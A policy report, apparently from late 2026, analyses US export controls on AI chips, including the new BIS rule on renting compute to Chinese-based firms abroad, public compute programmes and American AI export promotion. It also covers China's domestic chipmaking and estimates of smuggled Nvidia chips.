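In February 2026 Nvidia told investors that the American government had approved small quantities of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia had not yet earned any revenue from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. By November 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) described both of China's routes to Nvidia compute, buying cards that complied with the export rules and renting chips abroad, as running short.

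### Why renting was free until November 2026

Export controls had not covered renting because of how BIS interpreted "export". In January 2009 it told a company that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its rules, and it repeated this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this history. BIS treated sending a chip or a copy of a program abroad as an export, but not letting a foreigner use a program on an American server, provided the foreigner could not download the program or receive any controlled technology.

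That made sense in 2009, when few people thought computing power itself was worth denying to a rival. But after 2022, the Malaysian branch of a Chinese company needed a licence to own a single H100, and officials would presumably have refused it. The branch could still rent a thousand H100s from a local data centre without a licence.

BIS kept its definition of an export, but its rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to ship chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts as based there if its ultimate parent company is. The requirement depends on where the customer is based, and BIS applies it to data centres "wherever located", although *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the rule covers data centres located in embargoed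 countries.

A control on shipments alone would have missed chips already abroad, so BIS added two more triggers. The first applies when a data centre later takes on such customers. Export law already treats a change in a good's end use within a foreign country as a kind of transfer, and Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement applies to that change even if the data centre's owner had no part in the original sale. The second applies to data centres that were already serving such customers, which have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face "future export restrictions".

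Foreign-made products with only a small share of American content are normally exempt from American export rules. BIS also removed this exemption for listed American chips, so under the new control a chip remains subject to those rules after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

This works almost entirely as a control on a service, although its legal form is different. Officials controlling an object need to know its properties and destination on the day it ships, whereas officials controlling a service need to know who is currently using the equipment, who owns that user and how much it is using. Only the data-centre operator can find this out, so BIS expects operators to investigate their customers' ownership. An operator is better placed to do so than the inspectors who checked exported supercomputers in the 1990s, because it has a contract with the customer and can cut off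 access.

Some legal doubt remains. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rental arrangements "contestable", and Wiley judges that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely overturning it. Because the licence requirement applies to shipments abroad, a data centre in the United States that buys its chips there has no export to license when it rents them to a Chinese company.

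### How much is 12 million TPP?

BIS defined "significant" computing power as more than 12 million TPP in total, counting a customer's access at one data centre or across several that are networked so the operator can run them as a unit. The table shows where the limit falls for three Nvidia chips, assuming eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass the limit | Servers | Racks |
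|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 | 301 | 76 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 | 24 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 | 11 |

Nvidia also sells denser racks that hold 72 chips of the B200's generation. At most four of these racks fit under the limit, so the whole allowance would take up only a small part of one room. That allowance is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in a capped country import each year without a licence.

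It is still a useful amount of compute. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, or roughly 57 days. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. On 757 chips, just under the limit, the run would take about five months if the smaller cluster were equally efficient. A Chinese company could therefore still train a model of V3's size on rented chips without anyone needing a licence, but slowly, and the leading models of late 2026 took far more compute than V3.

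TPP measures a rate, so the limit depends on how much hardware a customer can use at once, not for how long. A customer can rent 757 H100s for a year, or 6.6 million chip-hours, and stay under the limit, while renting 10,000 for a day exceeds it with only 240,000 chip-hours. Such a limit makes sense if the concern is training large models, which needs many chips working together. It makes less sense for inference, because a company that only runs models can divide the work among separate sites. If it rented just under the limit from each of several unconnected operators, it would apparently stay outside the control.

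TPP also leaves out memory, so the H100 and H200 count equally towards the limit, although the H200's memory is 43 per cent faster.

The limit will probably cause the same trouble as the old supercomputer limits did. It fell from 758 chips to 334 in one chip generation, and it will fall again as chips improve unless BIS raises it. Morrison Foerster expects the limit and the method of adding up linked sites to be main subjects of the public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

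### Owning is harder than renting

BIS reviews rental licences case by case. That makes the rules for a company based in China rather uneven.

| What the company wants to do | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy chips shipped from the United States to China | Case-by-case review, with conditions | Presumption of denial |
| Buy chips for its branch in a third country | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
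| Rent more than 12 million TPP in a data centre abroad | Case-by-case review | Case-by-case review |
| Rent a smaller amount there | No licence because of the customer | No licence because of the customer |
| Rent any amount there for a commercial recommender system | No licence because of the customer | No licence because of the customer |

Officials will almost certainly refuse to let a Chinese company's branch in Thailand buy a B200, but they may let it rent several hundred from a neighbour. There is a reasonable case for the difference, because an owner keeps a chip for years and can move it, while an operator can end a rental the day a licence expires. But a company that rents chips for three months to train a model keeps the model when the rental ends, and BIS has now deleted entry 4E091, which controlled model weights.

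BIS calls the new control a logical extension of the existing ones. It uses "super intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", following an executive order that changed the government's term. The dangers it lists include better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation".

### Five countries and a warning to the rest

Rescinding the Diffusion Rule removed the worldwide licence requirement, and BIS went back to licensing by groups of countries. It then added five countries that are under no arms embargo: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips might be passed on to someone else. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

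In these five countries, buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS justifies the exemption on grounds of risk, and it is plausible that an American company, which answers to American courts, is less likely to pass chips on. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a head start in markets where governments want data centres of their own.

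The Diffusion Rule would have capped the quantity of chips going to well over a hundred countries. The new rule does not restrict most of them, including Poland and Switzerland, and sets no cap for the five. Whether Malaysia is better off depends on how officials handle the applications, since under a cap, a country at least knows how much it can have.

BIS also announced that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict imports from them, require licences for their chips, lower their standing in the export control system or blacklist companies there. This pressure resembles the 1951 threat to cut off aid to uncooperative countries, though the United States can now also withhold the chips.

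Two older provisions remain in force after the repeal, according to Morrison Foerster. One is an exception that lets manufacturers abroad receive controlled chips and technology for production. The other applies American controls to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the chips are going. Without it, most of the rules on Nvidia's chips would be easy to avoid, because the chips are made in Taiwan.

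### Reactions, and what Congress may do

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar called the November rule "an important step" and said America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the B200, for which officials presume they will deny export licenses, but the H200 had been for sale to Chinese buyers since January, at least formally.

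Nvidia began to police its customers before BIS released the rule. Downing reported on 9 November that it had set a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips abroad. The day after the release, according to Morales's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026), Nvidia warned customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. On 30 November it announced that non-US cloud companies must prove where their Nvidia chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. Location checks help against smuggling but not against renting, because a chip in Malaysia passes the check whoever is using it.

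The rule also exposed a disagreement inside the government. BIS announced it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency's own regulation. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump said he understood both sides. He left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

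That remark raises doubts about how firm these decisions are. If officials delay a control to protect trade talks, they are using it partly to bargain, much as presidents did when they tightened and loosened sales to the Soviet Union. Companies then have to guess how relations with China stand as well as read the rules.

Some members of Congress want to remove part of that discretion. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Lawler told colleagues that physical controls left China "a real tool to sidestep" American restrictions. The bill still matters after the November rule because it would write into law BIS's power over remote access, which the agency has so far regulated through its controls on shipments. A later administration would also find a law harder to withdraw than a rule.

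ABC News describes three other proposals before the Senate. One would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, as it can already review large arms sales. Another would have the Commerce Department track chips to keep them out of unauthorised places. A third would compel allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Any bill that has not passed both houses before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

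## Compute as infrastructure: public provision and export promotion

On 15 November 2026 BIS announced its limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. The next day the Commerce Department named 33 groups of American companies that will get help from American diplomats in selling their AI systems abroad (Stan 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The officials who run this export programme want compute to spread, and so do the governments in Europe and India that subsidise it. Their case rests on the economic ideas of infrastructure and general-purpose technology.

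### What makes a resource infrastructure

People usually recognise infrastructure by how it is supplied, as something large, expensive and long-lasting, like a bridge. Brett Frischmann, an American law professor, defined it by demand. In a draft article, Frischmann (2003) set three criteria: people can use the resource without using it up, at least until it gets crowded; they want it mainly for what they can do with it; and they use it for many purposes, including some, such as basic research, that nobody sells. In a review of Frischmann's later book, the legal scholar Yochai Benkler quotes a shorter definition, "shared means to many ends".

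The third criterion matters most for policy. A toll road company can charge a haulier much of what a trip is worth, but it can't charge a student for the benefit that strangers will get from the student's education, because the student can't collect that money either. An owner who follows the market will therefore favour uses that bring in revenue over uses that benefit people who don't pay. Frischmann proposes managing much infrastructure as a commons, which gives everyone access on the same terms, possibly including a price, whatever they want it for. According to *Infrastructure Commons in Economic Perspective*, users then don't need a licence, and neither the market nor the government has to "pick winners" among them.

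An end-use control, such as the one on rented chips, works the opposite way.

Frischmann also sorts infrastructure into commercial, public and social types, according to what its users produce. The argument for open access is weaker for the commercial type, whose users sell their products and can pay the market price. Compute is a mixture of these types. An advertising company that uses compute to rank posts needs no help from the state, but a university group that publishes its results has a much better claim to support.

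The second idea comes from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who argue in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* that a few technologies drive whole eras of growth. In their account, many industries use such a technology as an input, it has room to keep improving, and its improvement makes their research more productive. They thought the steam engine and the electric motor had probably played this part, and that semiconductors and computers might be doing so in their own time.

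Compute has all three marks. Nvidia's B200 has about seven times the processing performance of the A100, which is two generations older. The last mark is the hardest to measure, but language models are a fair example of it. Faster chips made it worthwhile to design larger models, and sales of those models then paid for faster chips.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also gave a reason for governments to step in. A chipmaker cannot collect all the value that its customers get from a better chip, and the customers cannot collect all the value that their inventions create for the chipmaker. Each side therefore waits for the other and invests too little. A large, steady buyer can lead both to invest more. But the theory does not show which countries should have the technology, since the productivity gains go to whoever adopts it, including a rival's arms industry. It is therefore compatible with both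 selling chips widely and withholding them.

### A chip-hour can be used only once

Compute does not fit Frischmann's first criterion, nonrivalrous use, well. Thousands of cars can share a road before they slow each other down, but a chip training one laboratory's model cannot serve anyone else at the same time. Chip time also cannot be stored, so idle hours are lost.

There are two partial exceptions. An operator running a trained model can answer many users in one pass, so those users share the chip to some extent. The products of compute can also be free to copy. Once a laboratory publishes a model's weights, any number of people can have them, though each still needs chips to run the model.

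Frischmann calls resources that can be shared up to a point "partially (non)rival". Benkler thinks this term may confuse more than it helps, since such resources are not scarce over much of their range. Leading AI chips are not scarce over only a small part of theirs. A data centre with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million, so on similar chips the centre could host about 300 such runs a year. A single laboratory training a much larger model could also use all the chips for months.

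*Natural Resources, Congestion, and the Feminist Future*, a reply to Frischmann about lakes and other natural resources, argues that equal access is not enough when users get in each other's way, and that somebody has to manage the competing uses. The same applies to chips, which have to be allocated by a price, a queue or a committee that judges proposals, and each method favours some users over others. Public compute programmes are therefore mostly systems for rationing, and their terms of access matter as much as their budgets.

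### What governments provide

The United States began its public provision of compute with researchers. A task force that Congress had ordered in 2020 recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared pool of computing power, data and software. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, started a pilot in January 2024, partly with computing time that companies donated. Researchers submit proposals, and reviewers decide who gets time.

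In September 2026 the NSF set up a permanent operations centre for the pool (Kelley 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run it jointly, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison 2026).

A month earlier the agency had announced $100 million for state and regional hubs. The National Science Foundation's *New NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs* lists researchers, students and educators as users, and state and local governments, universities, companies and charities as partners. Bennet (2026) reports in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* that there will be ten hubs at first. If they share the money equally, each will get $10 million.

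In July 2026 the European Commission invited companies to bid to build seven "gigafactories", data centres with at least 100,000 leading AI chips each. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the Commission is offering €10 billion and hopes to attract €20 billion of private money.

A budget of €30 billion for 700,000 chips is about €43,000 (roughly $49,000) per chip, which is tight for leading hardware because it must also cover the building, the power supply and the network. Much of the money is also still uncommitted. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, put the sum committed at about €1 billion when the bidding opened.

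The table compares these plans with two limits in American export rules. It assumes that every chip is a B200 and that a hub spends its whole grant on chips at the European cost.

| | B200 chips | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|
| One NSF regional hub | about 200 | 7 million |
| Most that a Chinese company can rent abroad before the data centre needs a licence | 333 | 12 million |
| Diffusion Rule cap for one country, 2025 to 2027 | about 21,900 | 790 million |
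| One European gigafactory | 100,000 | 3.6 billion |

An American hub would have less compute than BIS lets a Chinese company rent without a licence, unless the hub's partners add substantial funds of their own. A gigafactory in Poland would have needed more than four times Poland's entire allowance under the Diffusion Rule. European officials could hardly have planned seven such sites across the Union while they expected that rule to take effect.

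India's government has subsidised the use of private companies' chips rather than building its own data centres. In March 2024 its cabinet approved an AI programme of about $1.25 billion over five years. Officials invite private cloud companies to bid, ask them to match the lowest price, and pay up to 40 per cent of the bill for start-ups, researchers and students. By late 2025 the IT ministry counted about 38,000 chips in the scheme, at an average price of 65 rupees (about 75 US cents) per chip per hour.

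This is cheaper and quicker than construction, and it doesn't leave the state with ageing chips, but officials still have to choose who gets the compute. In 2025 they picked Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, to build an Indian language model and gave it 4,096 H100s for six months. That is about 18 million chip-hours, and the 4,096 chips were equivalent to more than a tenth of the later pool.

Of the ways governments can support compute, faster permitting costs them the least. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up approval of large AI data centres, in part by exempting more of them from full environmental review and by offering federal land. President Biden had also offered federal land that January, but had told developers to bring enough new clean power to match their needs. Faster permits add to the supply of compute, but the company that builds the data centre still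 picks its customers, so a university gains only if the extra supply lowers the price.

### Selling the whole American system

On the same day as the permit order, Trump signed another to promote AI exports. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), published in the Federal Register, told the Commerce Department to invite groups of companies to offer complete AI systems for sale abroad. Each package had to include hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for uses such as farming or health care. Companies also had to state how much of the hardware they made in the United States, but the order set no minimum. A minimum would have been difficult to set because most of Nvidia's chips came from Taiwan.

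The order gave the department 90 days to set up the programme. The department did not call for proposals until 1 April 2026. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout up to then as delayed and sometimes confused. Companies had three months to apply, and by July they had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

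The department had planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 days and decide within another 60, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026). On that schedule, it would have decided on all applications that were complete on arrival by mid-September. It made its first 33 decisions two months later.

One of them belongs to Salesforce, which mainly sells business software and will run AI agents on its own and other companies' models. Its inclusion suggests that the category is broad. From 30 November, companies could also apply for single deals without offering every layer.

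A chosen group gets help from American diplomats and easier access to federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. Stan also lists faster export-control reviews, but the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) offers only "priority consideration for transaction-specific export control engagement", which falls well short of a licence. Trump's order requires every package to comply with export controls, and applicants must disclose their links to countries of concern. *Promoting the Stack*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, quotes a further condition from the administration's AI plan, that the deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

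The administration has also made deals directly with governments. In November 2026 it agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). At $50,000 a chip, even $20 billion would buy 400,000. Under the Diffusion Rule, Qatar could have imported the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years.

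### Spread as a source of power

These officials do not regard compute as an ordinary good. Trump's order aims to extend American leadership in AI and to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". They want foreigners to have chips for much the same reason that BIS wants to keep some chips from China.

The argument depends on how hard it is to switch suppliers. A foreign ministry or bank that buys American chips hires engineers who know the American software for them. Those engineers write programs that would need changes, or a full rewrite, to run on Huawei's chips. The buyer then stores its data with an American cloud company and builds services on an American model. When the hardware wears out, buying more of the same is easiest. The seller gets steady income to fund the next generation of chips, and its government gains influence because it can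 threaten to withhold spare parts, updates or licences.

Soviet experience gives this some support, since chemical plants that bought Western equipment remained dependent on foreign suppliers for years. But Chinese officials saw the same danger in 2025 and discouraged companies from buying the H20, so dependence develops only where the buyer's government allows it.

It also worries allies in Europe, whose leaders, according to McNeil, fear that foreign suppliers could "weaponize" technology against them. A Commission report from June 2026 found that the EU's five largest cloud providers were all American, and warned that relying on them exposed data to foreign access and put continuity of service at risk. Gigafactories would give European companies an alternative to American clouds, but, as Stan points out, the chips inside would still be American.

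Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, promised in the April announcement to share a "sovereign AI stack" with the world and to cement America's position as its "indispensable engine". A country that depends on America to that extent has little sovereignty over its AI. American licensing also makes buyers more cautious. Malaysian and Brazilian companies came under a new licence requirement within days of American diplomats receiving their list of packages to sell. European satellite makers stopped using American parts to escape American rules, and buyers who remember this may want a second supplier.

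The programme might also change nothing. Winter-Levy and Tawil, in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), argue that officials should use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. The distinction matters because helping Nvidia sell chips in Germany that it would have sold anyway adds nothing to American influence there, whereas a subsidised loan might decide whether a poorer country buys from an American or a Chinese supplier. The count of 33 consortia doesn't show which kind of deal will follow.

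### What infrastructure status would add in law

Governments often call compute "infrastructure" when they mean only that they want more of it. The term matters in law when it brings duties. The main ones are those that the US Communications Act of 1934 places on carriers such as telephone companies, which must provide service on reasonable request and may not discriminate unreasonably in their prices or terms.

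American cloud companies have no such general duty. During a shortage, a company that also builds AI models may serve its own laboratory before a rival's.

A duty to serve would conflict only slightly with BIS's demand that data centres investigate their customers and turn some away, because a telephone company doesn't have to serve someone whom the law forbids it to serve. Customers whom the law allows are a harder problem. Cloud companies can now ban a dangerous use by contract or drop a customer on suspicion. Under a strict non-discrimination rule, they might have to keep that customer until a regulator acted, so legislators would have to write the dangerous uses into the law.

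Security standards are easier to add, and the EU already has them. Under a 2022 directive, cloud and data-centre companies must manage security risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident. Britain named data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, which gave operators more government help in an emergency but no new duties, so in November 2025 ministers introduced a bill to regulate data-centre security.

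Rules on priority in emergencies would change least in the United States. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets presidents order companies in any industry to put defence contracts ahead of others. The conditions on H200 sales similarly put American customers first.

### Cloud companies as utilities

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman would go further and regulate the largest cloud companies as utilities. Their *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a few firms control the chips, the cloud and the leading models, and that competition law acts too slowly because it usually waits for harm. The paper borrows rules that apply in advance from the older law of railways, banks and telephones. Cloud companies would have to treat customers alike, and the law could separate them from businesses that compete with those customers, much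 as lawmakers once barred railways from hauling their own coal. The government would also offer a public cloud as an alternative.

There is good evidence that the cloud market is concentrated. Britain's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1 per cent of customers changed provider in a year. A customer who can't easily leave is somewhat like a household with only one water company.

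But two large rivals and several smaller ones are not a monopoly. Governments usually regulate utilities because a second set of pipes would be wasteful, whereas a second data centre is useful when customers are queuing for chips. Price regulation also suits industries that change slowly. A regulator that took three years to approve a price per chip-hour would be setting it for hardware that customers no longer wanted. Guaranteeing a return on capital instead would give companies a reason to overbuild, a problem that the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson described in 1962.

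Separation also has drawbacks. Cloud companies have paid for much of the recent construction partly because they expect to profit from AI models, so banning them from that business might leave fewer chips to share. A ban would also fit poorly with American export policy, under which the government helps the same companies sell every layer together. Stan mentions reports that the administration will name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic "AI national champions", which is nearly the opposite of making them utilities.

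Rules on access avoid most of these objections because a regulator can require equal terms without setting a price. The European Union has adopted one such rule without classifying cloud companies as utilities. From 12 January 2027, its Data Act will bar them from charging customers for moving to a competitor.

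## Can access to AI chips be denied?

A government can withhold chips from some buyers, or ration them among others, only if it can find the chips and influence who gets them. Goodman and colleagues made this the third of their tests for supercomputer controls. They thought officials would start to lose track of a computer model once makers had sold between 200 and several thousand units. Nvidia sells AI chips by the million, so controls on them had little chance by that measure. But a server with eight AI chips is much harder to hide than a desktop computer, because it weighs well over 100 kilograms, costs several hundred thousand dollars and needs special power and cooling.

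The first full case that compute is controllable came from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They were writing about AI regulation in general, including safety rules, and they compared compute with data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of an AI model. They named four features that set compute apart:

- Compute is detectable. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, usually in one place, and they use a great deal of electricity.
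- Compute is excludable, meaning that a supplier can keep someone from having it. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but nobody can copy a chip without a chip factory.
- Compute is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and add up their speeds.
- Compute comes from a concentrated supply chain, in which a few companies control the essential steps.

They did not claim that existing controls were wise or effective, and they warned that denying chips to a country gives its own chipmakers a stronger incentive to make substitutes.

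Large data centres are much easier to detect than individual servers. In a site with 100,000 B200s, the chips alone draw about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city. A single eight-chip server draws about as much as five kitchen ovens. American officials can therefore learn that a Chinese company is building a huge data centre without learning how it got the chips.

### Few suppliers at each step

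Concentration has held up best of the four features. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the leading ones, including those designed by Nvidia's rivals. The market research firm TrendForce put TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking at about 70 per cent in mid-2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron still made nearly all high-bandwidth memory, though their shares had changed a good deal since 2023. According to Counterpoint, another research firm, SK Hynix had 62 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, Micron 21 and Samsung 17.

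The supply chain is narrowest at lithography, the step in which a machine prints the circuit pattern on the silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which print the finest patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it sell one to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

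Most of these companies are not American. The United States can stop Nvidia's sales by itself, but to control manufacturing, memory and lithography it needs Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands to cooperate, or it has to threaten their companies. CoCom's members depended on one another in the same way. But a Soviet buyer refused by one toolmaker could try dozens of others, while a chip designer refused by TSMC can turn only to Samsung or Intel for comparable manufacturing, and both are subject to the same American rules.

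### What China makes itself

China's largest foundry, SMIC, makes advanced chips with older lithography machines, which have to print the finest layers several times over. This costs more and spoils more chips. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend series, and for several years it relied heavily on silicon that TSMC had made for Huawei's shell companies. In 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected this stock to run out within nine months. It also forecast that SMIC would soon be able to replace it, since Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are printed) a month and SMIC would have capacity for a conservatively estimated 45,000. SemiAnalysis thought the shortage would then be in high-bandwidth memory, which the United States had banned from sale to China in December 2024.

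Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress a much lower figure for Chinese output in June 2025, saying that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because Kessler had a reason to portray the controls as working and SemiAnalysis was looking at later months, when SMIC would have expanded.

The quality gap is easier to measure. Huawei's Ascend 910C does about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 12,500. That is four-fifths of an H100 and a third of a B200. In September 2025 Huawei published a roadmap for its next chips. The first, the Ascend 950, due in 2026, had a TPP of only 8,000 because it used one piece of silicon, while the 910C joins two in one package. Its planned successors were faster, but a company with good access to manufacturing would be unlikely to plan a step down.

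Chinese companies can also get round controls on chipmaking equipment. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a 2024 article by SemiAnalysis, describes two SMIC buildings joined by a bridge that carries wafers. The United States had blacklisted one building, but the other could import tools for making older chips. The article also estimates that a network of factories linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment.

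### Did the controls speed China up?

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, declared less than a year after the first AI chip controls that they were failing. Huawei had just released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, a generation of chip that the United States had hoped to keep out of Chinese factories. (The number is a label for how advanced the process is, and smaller is better.)

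People who blame the controls for this progress argue that they created demand for Chinese chips. Before 2022 a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a Huawei chip that was slower than Nvidia's and came with worse software. The controls gave such companies a reason, and their orders paid for the development of better chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wanted the controls lifted, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. But a ban on a company's best products will reduce its market share whether or not its competitors improve, so the figure is better evidence that Huawei gained customers than that it became better at making chips.

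Others reply that China would have made these chips anyway. As Sastry and colleagues noted, it had been working towards independence in chips long before BIS published its first AI chip rule in October 2022. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014. In July 2022, the analysis firm TechInsights found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, so SMIC had developed the process behind the Huawei phone before the AI chip controls existed. Earlier American restrictions may still have had an influence, since the United States had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

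Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking equipment affect Chinese chipmakers in opposite ways. Banning Nvidia's chips gives them customers, but banning EUV machines limits what they can make. TSMC began mass production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about three or four years behind when it made its own. At the end of 2025 TechInsights found that SMIC's newest process still fell well short of the 5-nanometre process that TSMC had used since 2020, a gap of more than five years. The controls probably increased Chinese investment, but SMIC has not caught up. Under free trade it would have had better machines and fewer guaranteed customers, and nobody knows which would have mattered more.

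### Older chips in larger numbers

A buyer who cannot get the best chips can use more of the weaker ones. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips and does about 1.7 times as many operations a second as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, but uses roughly four times as much power. The table shows how many of each Nvidia chip would match the total processing performance of 100,000 B200s. The comparison leaves out the time that larger systems lose to communication between chips.

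| Chip | Number needed | Power for the chips alone |
|---|---|---|
| B200 | 100,000 | 100 megawatts |
| H100 or H200 | 227,000 | 159 megawatts |
| A100 | 721,000 | 288 megawatts |
| H20 | 1.52 million | 608 megawatts |

Chips are harder for China to get than electricity, since it builds power stations faster than any other country. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. Together they had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. China's entire stock of H20s would therefore roughly match one site with 100,000 B200s, and the H20s are spread among many companies.

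The stock inside China also includes A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold legally in 2023. A new rule can stop repairs and replacements for these chips but can't remove them. Legal sales have added little since April 2025, and by late February 2026 Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

### How many chips do smugglers bring in?

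Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. It is 90 per cent confident that the figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of the AI compute in China and about 3 per cent of the world's. Epoch AI converts chips to H100 equivalents by their 8-bit speed, so the total does not reflect differences in memory.

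The group reached this figure in two ways. On the supply side, it listed the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. It reduced this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Then it increased it because investigators miss most smuggling. Nobody knows what share they catch, so Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A rough version of the sum shows how it works. If half of the alleged chips reached China and investigators saw a quarter of all smuggling, then

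282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

which is close to Epoch AI's supply-side median of 530,000. The detection rate matters most. At 10 per cent, the same sum gives 1.4 million, and at 80 per cent it gives 176,000.

On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by how many chips each sold. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, some handling a few chips and others thousands. Epoch AI assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It raised the result a little because some buyers arrange their own smuggling. It then ran both calculations many times with random values from each range and combined the results.

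CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, used a similar method for 2024 alone, and its median estimate was 140,000 smuggled chips. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100s | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Zakaria | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, from known cases | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
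| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 per cent of the total from known cases, and no court has ruled on either.

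### Supermicro and Megaspeed

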